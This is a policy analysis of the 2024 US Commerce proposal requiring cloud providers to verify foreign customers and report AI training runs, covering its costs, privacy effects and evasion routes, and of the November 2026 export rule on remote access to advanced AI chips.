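| Uses a stolen or invented identity | Sometimes | A false name, and perhaps a payment method used elsewhere |
| Pays an American to open the account | Probably not | A real person whom the police can question |
| Breaks into an existing customer's account | No | The name of the victim |
| Rents from a foreign reseller of American servers | Only if the reseller checks properly | Whatever the reseller kept |
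| Rents from a foreign provider | No, because the rule does not apply | Nothing from an American company |

In its comments, the US-China Business Council said attackers were entirely capable of giving providers valid company and identity details. CCIA and ten other associations said in a joint letter that attackers were unlikely to provide legitimate details. Both can be right about different attackers. An intelligence agency can register a real company with real directors, while a criminal may find it easier to buy a stolen identity.

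The Institute for Security and Technology thought attackers would recruit more Americans as "strawman" subscribers or invent American identities supported by an American internet address. It expected the requirements to be a "mere inconvenience" to sophisticated state attackers and feared they would create a false sense of security. The institute's *Trust & Safety in Cloud Services* describes a robust criminal market in stolen login details for cloud accounts, many of which their owners no longer use. Buyers of these accounts do not go through sign-up.

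With these routes available, identity checks would very probably not have kept out a well-funded intelligence agency. The effect on ordinary criminals is harder to predict. Commerce described attackers who constantly abandon servers and rent new ones, so an attacker who had to pass a check each time might need a steady supply of identities. That would cost money and create more chances for mistakes. But one good false identity could work at several providers, because the proposal did not require them to compare customers. The committee's briefers also warned that attackers' demand for identities would enlarge the market for stolen ones, which would harm the people whose details criminals steal.

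The i2Coalition argued that rented servers posed no special danger, since a criminal could buy a cheap used computer and connect it to an open wireless network. This is unconvincing for an attacker abroad, who can rent a server with an American internet address within minutes and add 50 more without leaving home. The i2Coalition's stronger point was that a provider, unlike the seller of a used computer, can watch for abuse and switch the machine off.

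### Stopping attackers and tracing them

A check that fails to prevent an attack can still help investigators trace the account afterwards, which was Commerce's other aim. If Norvane, the invented foreign company from earlier examples, paid an American student to open its account, the student would pass every check. But the FBI would have the student's real name and address, and could ask the student about the payment.

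Investigators can use even false details to link attacks, such as when an attacker gives the same invented company and telephone number for ten accounts. The committee described a similar use of domain name records, which helped investigators even though people can easily lie when they register a domain. In recent years, registrars have published less information about who owns each domain to comply with foreign privacy laws. The committee said this had made it harder to discover which domains belonged to the same attacker.

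Private-sector briefers told the committee that identity checks had not been shown to help investigations. That is true, but the lack of evidence does not show that the checks would fail. They would probably help modestly at large American providers, which normally already hold an email address and payment details. They would help more at foreign resellers that keep no useful records.

If attackers moved to foreign providers, the FBI would lose its quick access to records, as BSA warned in its comments on special measures. But an intelligence agency that collects information abroad might find its work easier, because one reason attackers rent American servers is to avoid government surveillance by making their traffic look domestic.

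Feldgoise and Dohmen asked Commerce to state a clear objective based on a practical account of the threat. This was good advice, because Commerce wanted both to keep attackers out and to trace them, without deciding which had priority, and the two aims call for different rules. To keep attackers out, a provider must check customers before they get a server, but to trace them it can often finish the checks later, and how long it keeps payment and login records matters more.

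### Who wanted verification?

Identity checks had broader support in 2021 than the 2024 debate suggests. The Bureau of Industry and Security reported that commenters in 2021, despite their worries about cost, "generally supported" verifying all prospective customers. Many also wanted law enforcement to have easier access to domain name companies' records, which had become harder to obtain since the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation took effect.

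The film industry wanted identity checks to help copyright owners pursue the people who run pirate sites. According to TorrentFreak's *MPA Wants Stricter Online Identity Checks to Catch Pirates*, the Motion Picture Association was concerned about website operators who sign up with false or unconfirmed identities, and wanted hosting companies and similar services to verify them.

Identity checks may work better against pirate sites than against attackers. A pirate site needs to stay online and attract visitors, so its operator cannot abandon a server every few days. But running a pirate site does not by itself meet Commerce's definition of malicious cyber activity. The film industry's support is therefore evidence that identity records are useful, but weaker evidence that they would prevent cyberattacks.

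Some of the government officials who briefed the advisory committee favoured checks because a standard set of data would help them monitor threats. In 2024, Feldgoise and Dohmen supported the checks, and the Center for AI Policy wanted stricter enforcement. Voci, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, instead asked the government to revise or rescind Trump's order itself.

### What did Commerce think the rule would cost?

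Commerce estimated that the rule would cost American companies between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year, with one-time costs spread over ten years. The upper figure is more than 600 times the lower one, mainly because Commerce did not know how many companies it would regulate.

The low estimate covers 25 core providers. For the high estimate, Commerce added all 1,812 firms in the census category for telecommunications resellers, though it conceded that most of them probably did not sell IaaS. The i2Coalition preferred the category for hosting and data processing, which has more than 17,000 firms. That category may also be too broad, but it at least includes the hosting companies that the rule was about.

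Commerce assumed that each check would take an operations manager 20 minutes. At its rate of about $118 an hour, including benefits and overheads, one check would cost $38.94. The low estimate for carrying out the checks, $77,880, covers 2,000 checks, 100 at each of 20 providers. The high estimate, $71.5 million, covers 1,000 checks at each of 1,837 providers.

In the high estimate, keeping the written programs up to date costs $72.8 million a year, more than checking the customers. Commerce assumed that every provider might need to revise its program three times a year. By requiring only one update a year, it could have saved providers two-thirds of that cost, or nearly $50 million, without dropping any identity checks.

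The estimate also leaves out several costs:

- It counts new accounts only, although providers would also have had to verify existing foreign customers.
- For setting up a program, it allows two weeks of a manager's time and nothing for software, secure storage or an outside verification service.
- It assumes at most 1,000 relevant new accounts per provider each year, which looks far too low for the largest companies.

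A member of the i2Coalition estimated that a smaller company would need at least a year of engineering work and more than $1 million to build an identity-check system. That is one company's figure, and a firm that bought a ready-made service might pay less. But an estimate of two weeks of a manager's time is too low for a provider that has never collected identity documents and would have to rebuild its sign-up process.

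On the third point, the i2Coalition noted that the internet has nearly 200 million active websites and that more than a billion people use VPNs. These figures suggest that the cost would rise steeply if Commerce applied the rule to delivery networks and proxies, as it said it would in the preamble, although they don't measure how many foreign customers open accounts with American companies each year.

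Commerce also estimated that a report on an AI training run would take 20 minutes on average. That might be enough time for a provider to copy a customer's billing details, but hardly enough to find out about the customer's security incidents over four years, estimate the number of operations and certify that everything was correct.

### Is a bank's review a fair comparison?

The i2Coalition contrasted Commerce's $39 figure with a 2022 survey of global banks by Fenergo, a company that sells compliance software. The banks spent $500 to $4,500 on each customer review and took 31 to 210 days to complete it.

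| Providers | New accounts each | Cost per check | Yearly cost of checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (Commerce's low estimate) | 100 | $38.94 | $77,880 |
| 1,837 (Commerce's high estimate) | 1,000 | $38.94 | $71.5 million |
| 17,000 | 1,000 | $38.94 | $662 million |
| 1,837 | 1,000 | $500 | $919 million |
| 1,837 | 1,000 | $4,500 | $8.3 billion |

The comparison with banks is unfair for most cloud customers. According to the i2Coalition, 97 percent of the banks surveyed had between 500 and 3,000 full-time staff working on customer reviews, and most completed between 2,000 and 4,000 reviews a month. At 160 working hours per employee a month, that is roughly 20 to 240 hours of staff time per review. No bank spends that long on an ordinary personal account, so the survey must largely describe reviews of complicated business customers.

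The banking rule that Commerce copied covers only identification, but banks also have to ask for more. A full bank review may examine a customer's business and the source of its money. Section 7.302 did not require cloud providers to examine either.

The survey is more relevant to large corporate customers. To find the beneficial owners of such a customer, a provider might have to trace shares through several holding companies, which would realistically take more than twenty minutes. A useful estimate would have separated individuals from large corporate customers. An automated check on an individual could cost much less than $39, while a review of an international company might cost hundreds of dollars.

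### The benefits Commerce did not count

Commerce did not quantify the rule's benefits because it lacked the data. It described how much damage cyberattacks cause, but not how many attacks the rule would prevent or help to solve. Much of its discussion concerns attackers who exploit weaknesses in cloud products, which verifying customers' identities would not fix.

Commerce could have estimated how many attacks the rule would need to prevent to justify its cost, even though national security is hard to price. For example, if a typical serious attack costs its victims $1 million, a rule that costs $171.7 million a year would have to prevent 172 attacks a year to break even. Readers could then have judged whether that was plausible. The benefit of faster investigations would have needed a separate estimate, such as the number of cases in which investigators could not proceed because they lacked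 a customer's name.

NetChoice (2024), a trade association for internet companies, also discussed how to weigh the costs of verification against its benefits. Commerce gave commenters little help with that. It considered issuing no rule, which it said the executive orders did not allow, and exempting small companies, which it rejected because attackers could use those companies. It did not estimate the cost of the abuse deterrence programs it offered as an alternative, so nobody could compare the cost of monitoring behaviour with the cost of checking identities.

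The i2Coalition argued that a court could strike down the rule as "arbitrary and capricious" because Commerce had neither counted the full costs nor shown that the rule would work. Courts do not generally require an agency to express every benefit in dollars, but they expect it to address serious evidence against its position. Commerce would therefore have needed a good answer to the advisory committee before issuing a final rule.

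Several groups also expected the checks to take money from better defences. CCIA said the costs would impede companies' own efforts to prevent abuse. This is a real risk at a small hosting firm where the same two people handle security and compliance. A large provider could hire more staff, so the checks would mostly cost it money.

### Privacy and the people who need it

The Global Network Initiative is a coalition of companies, human rights groups, investors and academics. Its *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* (2024) objected to the idea that better security requires collecting more personal data. Like CDT, the initiative feared that stores of customer records would attract hackers, and it expected governments to demand the records too. It was particularly worried for civil society groups and marginalised people around the world.

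A briefer had told the advisory committee that people living under authoritarian governments might stop using American servers for fear that their own security services would learn what they had told the provider. These people could be harmed by giving up a safer service, even if nobody leaked or demanded their records. The Consumer Choice Center's *Overbearing KYC Identity Requirements for Cloud Providers Put Consumers at Risk* (2024) also described the rule as a threat to free speech online.

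The film industry's interest in the records supports part of this concern, because it shows that other parties would want information that Commerce meant for national security. Trump's order required Commerce to limit third parties' access to the data except where the law otherwise allowed it, so a copyright owner with a valid subpoena might have been able to obtain a customer's name. Commerce could have reduced this risk by allowing the records to be used only to investigate cyberattacks, though it might have needed Congress to make that restriction binding on courts.

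The Global Network Initiative also feared that senior managers could become personally liable under § 7.306. Under that section, a board or senior manager only has to approve and help oversee an abuse deterrence program, which a provider can choose not to have. The real danger to individuals came from the criminal penalties for wilful violations.

European privacy law posed a more general problem. In 2020 the European Union's highest court struck down an arrangement for sending personal data to the United States, partly because of American surveillance. The European Commission approved a replacement in July 2023. Briefers told the committee that Europeans might see identity checks aimed at foreigners as a new surveillance program. In their joint letter, CCIA and the other associations warned that this could increase tension over the new arrangement.

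The comparison with surveillance is only partly right. Under the identity rules, providers would keep customers' names until someone demanded them. They would routinely send names to Commerce only in the AI reports. But Commerce wanted investigators to have access to the records, and a European customer might not find the difference reassuring. Commerce said it had tried to make the rule consistent with foreign privacy laws, reasoning that the data was either unprotected or exempt, but it did not say which exemptions applied.

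### Would customers leave American clouds?

The advisory committee's briefers, the US-China Business Council and the i2Coalition all predicted that foreign customers would move to providers that asked fewer questions. The reasoning is sound, but there is very little evidence of how many would leave. One briefer told the committee that another government's identity rules had significantly affected the briefer's business because customers did not want to supply the information. The committee did not name the country or give any figures.

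A government briefer explained that foreign customers had not complained about American banks' identity checks because banks elsewhere must ask similar questions. Cloud customers who dislike giving an American company their passport, however, could choose a foreign provider. This is a good reason to coordinate with allies before introducing such a rule, or at least to keep the checks quick.

The i2Coalition expected the greatest losses among business customers, which would have to disclose sensitive information about their owners. This prediction seems doubtful for existing customers. A company that has built its systems around one provider's tools may need months to move, while a person renting one small server can leave in an afternoon. The company has also probably given its bank much of the same information already. New business customers are a greater concern, because they can compare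 providers before committing to one.

The US-China Business Council argued that foreign governments were already becoming more protective, and cited a Mexican law that requires certain payment companies to keep access to cloud providers in more than one legal jurisdiction. The law is not a response to identity checks, so it is weak evidence of their effect. But it suggests that American providers already had to persuade some foreign customers and governments to depend on them, and a rule that singled out foreigners would have made that harder.

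Some of the departing customers would be attackers. Their departure would count as a success for prevention, even though providers would record it as lost revenue. Neither Commerce nor its critics tried to estimate attackers' share of the lost business.

### Evidence since 2024

Later evidence on whether identity checks deter cloud abuse is indirect. In April 2026, The Washington Times (2026) reported on a government advisory about Chinese hackers who route their attacks through networks of hijacked devices. According to the advisory, the tactic is not new, but these hackers now use it "strategically, and at scale". An attacker can use a hijacked router without opening a cloud account, so a check at sign-up could not expose them. This supports the advisory committee's view that the most capable attackers have other options. It does not show that they have stopped renting servers, or that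 checks would be useless against those who still do.

In November 2025 the NSA (2025) and other agencies issued guidance on "bulletproof" hosting companies, which knowingly rent servers to criminals and ignore complaints, so criminals evidently still use rented servers. A bulletproof host outside the United States would be unlikely to check its customers' identities because of an American rule. But if it obtained its servers from an American provider, it would count as a foreign reseller, and the provider would have to act on evidence that the host was not checking its customers' identities.

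Researchers could test the checks more directly by comparing how many abuse complaints providers receive per thousand new accounts, since providers already differ in how strictly they check new customers. But stricter providers may attract different customers, so a better test would be for a few companies to apply stricter checks to a random half of their applicants for several months. Comparing complaints about the two groups would show whether the stricter checks prevented abuse. To learn whether the checks helped investigators trace attackers, researchers would have to ask investigators how often a verified name led them to a suspect they could not otherwise have found.

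## What became of the proposal, and who judges foreign compute customers now?

Commerce does not appear to have issued a final rule, so it never put the identity checks to any such test. Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order*, an entry in a private tracker of digital regulation, lists no event after comments closed in April 2024 and gives the status as "processing consultation". The tracker might not record a quiet withdrawal, but it would probably include a final rule covering every American cloud provider. The proposal therefore seems to be dormant.

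Because the rule is only a proposal, it does not require American providers to verify foreign customers or report training runs, and Commerce cannot use it to bar anyone.

Proposed rules do not expire, so Commerce could in principle still finalize this one. Issuing the 2024 text unchanged would be unwise because it contains contradictions, the comments and cost estimates are more than two years old, and one of the two executive orders behind it has been revoked.

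### Which parts could Commerce still issue?

President Trump revoked Biden's AI order, Executive Order 14110, on the first day of his second term, through Executive Order 14148. He left his own 2021 order on cloud customers, Executive Order 13984, in place. The White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2025), a notice Trump signed that March, lists both orders among the steps taken against foreign cyberattacks and marks only Biden's as revoked.

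The notice extended the 2015 cyber emergency for one year beyond 1 April 2025. It contains no instructions to Commerce about the 2021 order. The president's powers under IEEPA depend on a declared emergency, so to issue a final rule now, Commerce would need both a presidential order delegating those powers and an emergency still in force through a later renewal or a new declaration.

| Part of the proposal | Order behind it | Could Commerce still issue it? |
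|---|---|---|
| Customer identification programs (§ 7.302) | Trump's | Yes, during an emergency |
| Exemption for abuse deterrence (§ 7.306) | Trump's | Yes, during an emergency |
| Special measures (§ 7.307) | Trump's | Yes, during an emergency |
| Identity checks by foreign resellers (§ 7.303) | Mainly Biden's | Doubtful |
| AI training reports (§ 7.308) | Biden's | Not without a new order |

Resellers are the hardest case. A foreign reseller is a foreign customer, so a provider could still have to identify it under Trump's order, but the explicit duty to make the reseller check its own customers came from Biden's order. Commerce might argue, correctly, that the checks would be pointless without that duty, but a court could answer that Trump's order does not mention it. Leaving the duty out would reopen the gap that resellers had left in the 2021 scheme.

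Removing the AI reports would be easier, but Commerce would also have to delete the question about detecting training runs from the certification form and drop the likelihood of such runs from the criteria for choosing which providers to assess.

### Renting chips that a company cannot buy

Export controls, which restrict what people may send abroad and to whom, now matter more than the proposed rule for the foreign customers that use the most computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security already used them to keep advanced AI chips from China and other countries under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5 in its regulations).

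Companies from those countries can also operate elsewhere. According to guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), exporters have needed a licence since November 2023 to supply such chips to any company headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever the company will use them. In January 2025, the Biden administration incorporated part of this requirement into a worldwide licensing scheme, the AI Diffusion Rule. The Trump administration announced four months later that it would not enforce the scheme, and exporters wondered whether the older requirement still applied. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that the Bureau's guidance confirmed it did.

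These controls applied to buying chips, not renting them. The Bureau of Industry and Security had said in 2009, and again in 2014, that selling computing capacity over a network was not an export. The law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that export controls therefore did not stop a data centre from giving remote access to customers in places where it could not have shipped the hardware without a licence. A Chinese company that could not get chips for its own data centre in Malaysia could rent the same chips from a neighbouring one.

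In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security narrowed this opening a little with guidance. It warned that companies might need a licence if they knew that chips would be used to train AI models for customers headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau, and that the models would be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. In separate guidance, it listed red flags for illegal diversion of chips. Companies still had the difficult task of judging what a customer's model was for.

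### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026, replaces that question about purpose with questions about where the customer is headquartered and how much computing power it will receive. A new section of the export regulations, § 744.24, requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if the sender has "knowledge" that the centre will supply a "significant" volume of computing power to a company headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau. The same applies if only the company's ultimate parent is headquartered there. The rule covers running models as well as training them.

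The rule regulates the hardware instead of the service. Renting out a server may not be an export, but shipping a chip to a data centre is, so the Bureau of Industry and Security can make permission for the shipment depend on who will use the chip. A data centre that already has its chips also needs a licence if it starts supplying significant computing power to a covered customer.

*Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes restrictions on data centres in arms-embargoed countries, which were already under chip controls. The new restriction is mainly on data centres in third countries, such as Malaysia, that serve customers from the embargoed ones.

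The Bureau of Industry and Security added a second, simpler restriction based on destination. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States and the exporter files certain reports. The government judged that these five countries pose a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Secretary of Commerce can add others after consulting the Secretary of State or the National Security Advisor. Under the 2024 proposal, the Secretary would have had to consult six officials before barring a country's residents from American servers.

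The 2026 rule also took effect before the public could comment on it, whereas the 2024 proposal drew 522 submissions and produced no rule. Johnson reports that Commerce relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allowed it to act without prior notice. The 2026 rule already binds companies, but they have good reason to comment by the 19 January 2027 deadline because it is an interim rule, which the agency can amend.

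The Bureau of Industry and Security issued the rule but, in its press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), attributed both the drafting and the direction to the Treasury and the National Security Council. (The administration now uses "super intelligence" to mean artificial intelligence in general.) So the White House and the Treasury, as much as Commerce, made the central risk judgment that customers from these countries should not rent advanced chips in bulk without permission.

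### How much computing power is "significant"?

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as an aggregate "total processing performance" of more than 12,000,000. Export regulators calculate this score for a chip by multiplying its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the numbers it handles.

Nvidia's H100 can perform about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a score of about 16,000. A customer would reach the limit of 12,000,000 with about 750 H100s, or with fewer chips if they were faster.

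This threshold is much lower than the one in Biden's order. Running at 40 percent of their peak speed, 750 such chips would perform roughly 10<sup>25</sup> operations in a year and would need more than ten years to reach the 10<sup>26</sup> operations at which Biden's interim reporting duty began. At a dollar per chip-hour, renting them would cost about $6.6 million a year. A customer could need that many chips just to run a popular AI service.

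Suppose Norvane, the invented company from earlier examples, has its headquarters in China and rents 10,000 H100s from a data centre in Malaysia. Its cluster scores 160 million, more than 13 times the limit, and the operator can work this out from its own inventory. On this point the rule is far easier to apply than § 7.308 of the 2024 proposal, because the operator does not have to estimate how efficiently Norvane's software runs or guess whether "research" means training a model.

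The limit applies to a single data centre or to "linked" ones, which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data so that they operate as one. An operator therefore cannot avoid the rule by spreading Norvane's chips over several buildings that work together. But if Norvane rents 700 chips from each of ten unconnected operators, each operator stays below the limit. Splitting the chips this way would slow a large training run but matter much less for running a finished model, because separate copies can answer separate users.

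It is also unclear whether the limit applies to each customer separately or to all covered customers combined. The Bureau of Industry and Security's explanation of the control refers to computing power for "an entity", which suggests a limit for each customer. Morrison Foerster's summary refers to "companies", and the firm advises operators to consider separating the computing power that serves covered customers from the rest. If twenty Chinese customers each rent 100 H100s from a data centre, none comes near the limit, but together they use 2,000 chips, well above it. Morrison Foerster identifies the threshold and the method of aggregation as key issues for public comment.

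### What must the operator find out?

An operator can count its own chips, but it needs outside information to determine where a customer's ultimate parent is based. The Bureau of Industry and Security requires data centres and chip exporters to conduct "robust due diligence on their customers", but its summary of the rule does not include a list of records like the one in § 7.302 of the 2024 proposal.

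An operator needs a licence because of where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, but the operator's due diligence must extend to "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons in D:5 countries or Macau. Suppose Norvane is a French company with no parent, and someone living in Shanghai owns 30 percent of it. The headquarters test alone does not require a licence, because Norvane is not headquartered in China, but the operator is still supposed to find the owner. Taken literally, "any" ownership includes even a single share, whereas the 2024 proposal set a threshold of 25 percent.

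The wider inquiry makes sense as a way to detect fronts. An owner in Shanghai is a reason to ask whether Norvane makes its decisions in Paris or only has an office there. The Bureau of Industry and Security should still tell operators what to do when they find such an owner and get a plausible answer. Otherwise a cautious operator may turn away every customer with a Chinese investor, and a lenient one may just record the investor's name and continue serving the customer.

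Resellers complicate the task, as they did in 2024. The rule covers "direct or indirect" access and computing power supplied "to or for" a covered company, so an operator that rents 10,000 chips to a Singaporean reseller has to ask who the reseller's customers are. A chip exporter has to ask about the customers of the data centre that wants its chips. Each company depends on information that the next one may consider a commercial secret.

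The new control also has an exception that depends on what the customer does. An operator needs no licence to supply "commercial recommender systems", such as the software that an online retailer uses to suggest products. The Bureau of Industry and Security reasons that these do not pose the same threat to national security. The exception is sensible policy, but it brings back the problem that the capacity limit had avoided. A Chinese retailer can use the same chips to suggest products and to train a language model, and the operator may see only that the chips are busy. Operators could ask for a written promise and reserve a right to inspect, although a promise is weak protection against a customer that intends to lie.

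### The judgments in 2024 and 2026

| Judgment | 2024 proposal | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Which companies have to check | American providers, and foreign resellers through them | Chip exporters, and operators of data centres abroad |
| Which customers are dangerous | Providers assess their foreign customers; Commerce may bar attackers | The government decides, by headquarters |
| Which use is dangerous | Commerce defines it; providers work out whether a customer's training fits | The government sets a capacity limit; operators apply the recommender exception |
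| What the company has to learn | Who the customer and its main owners are | Where the customer and its ultimate parent are based, and who owns or controls it |
| Whether to serve the customer | Usually the provider | The government, through a licence |

The 2026 rule contains versions of three ideas that commenters proposed in 2024, though its drafters may not have read the comments. Voci and other industry representatives asked Commerce to focus on countries of concern, BSA asked for a threshold based on computation, and Egan and Heim wanted the government to be able to stop service to a dangerous customer.

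The last row shows the largest change. Under § 7.308, a provider could have begun a training run and told Commerce two weeks later. Now an operator needs permission before it starts supplying significant computing power to a covered customer. The Bureau of Industry and Security will review applications case by case, so neither approval nor refusal is certain.

This review is more lenient than the policy for companies that want chips of their own. Under a January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026), exports to companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau face a presumption of denial, even if the chips are going elsewhere. Norvane's Chinese parent would face that presumption if it applied to equip its own data centre in Malaysia, while a Malaysian operator could apply to serve Norvane with no presumption either way. One possible justification is that the operator can switch off a rented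 chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security describes the rule as bringing remote access closer to the controls on shipments, but the rule leaves a considerable gap between the two.

The 2026 rule also covers companies that the 2024 proposal did not, such as an American provider's Irish subsidiary. If that subsidiary operates a data centre with advanced chips, § 744.24 now applies to it. The same is true of a Malaysian company with no American owner, because export controls apply to the chip wherever it goes. According to Morrison Foerster, they still apply after the chip is built into a foreign-made product.

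### What follows from a mistake?

The licence duty depends on knowledge, in the export-control sense that Commerce also borrowed for the AI reports in 2024. So an operator that investigates Norvane seriously but is deceived by forged company records would have a good defence. This is more lenient than the 2024 identification rules, under which Commerce could apparently have fined a provider for an honest failure. But the defence depends on how thoroughly the operator investigated, and an official can decide afterwards that its due diligence was not "robust".

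The licence requirement is harder to apply when an operator learns about a customer's ownership after the contract begins. Suppose it learns in June that a customer it has served since January has a Chinese parent. The Bureau of Industry and Security says that a data centre needs a licence if it "starts providing" significant computing power to such a company after the original export. That wording fits a new customer better than an existing one whose parent has just been discovered. The operator would be wise to suspend the service and ask the Bureau, since it can no longer claim ignorance.

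The maximum fines are similar to those in the proposal. Under the Export Control Reform Act, the civil penalty for a violation can reach $300,000, before adjustment for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction. Unlike the cloud proposal, the export regulations also offer leniency to companies that report their own violations.

For a data centre, losing its supply of chips could be worse than a fine. The Bureau of Industry and Security warns that it may put foreign persons involved in evasion on the Entity List, its list of foreign parties that need a licence to receive American goods, or temporarily ban exports to them. It may also impose import restrictions or stricter chip licensing on countries that tolerate evasion. An honest operator in Thailand could then lose business because its government had failed to supervise a dishonest one. The country ban among the proposed special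 measures would have had the same fault.

Operators that already serve covered customers have the least time. A data centre that supplied significant computing power to one before the rule's publication must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". The Bureau of Industry and Security can hardly expect all of these operators to trace their customers' parent companies, apply and receive an answer by then. It would have been fairer to let an operator continue while an application filed on time was pending.

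The rule may also create problems for operators over their past conduct. Morrison Foerster notes that it contains "contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centre deployments that gave these customers remote access. If the government now treats those deployments as violations, it will presumably be punishing some operators who relied on its published view that cloud computing was not an export.

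### Customers whom nobody has to judge

The new rule covers exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. An American company that buys a chip and installs it in Virginia does none of these. If Norvane, which has its headquarters in China, rented 10,000 chips in Virginia instead of Malaysia, the rule would apparently not require a licence. The AI reports in the 2024 proposal would have covered Norvane if its model was reportable and the provider knew of the training. The older export controls would still apply if the American company knew that it was supporting weapons work or military intelligence.

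The Remote Access Security Act, a bill the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, could fill this gap by extending the export control statute to remote access. Commerce could then control access without relying on the movement of a chip, and it would decide which kinds of access need a licence. Providers would presumably still have to find out who was using their services.

The rule also does nothing about the attackers who prompted the proposal. The Bureau of Industry and Security mentions cyber-espionage only as one possible use of an advanced AI model. Norvane originally ordered ten ordinary servers and used them to probe other people's machines. That order is far below any threshold for AI chips, and an attacker may not need an AI chip at all. For a customer like Norvane, the American provider still decides what to ask, how much to believe and when to close the account.
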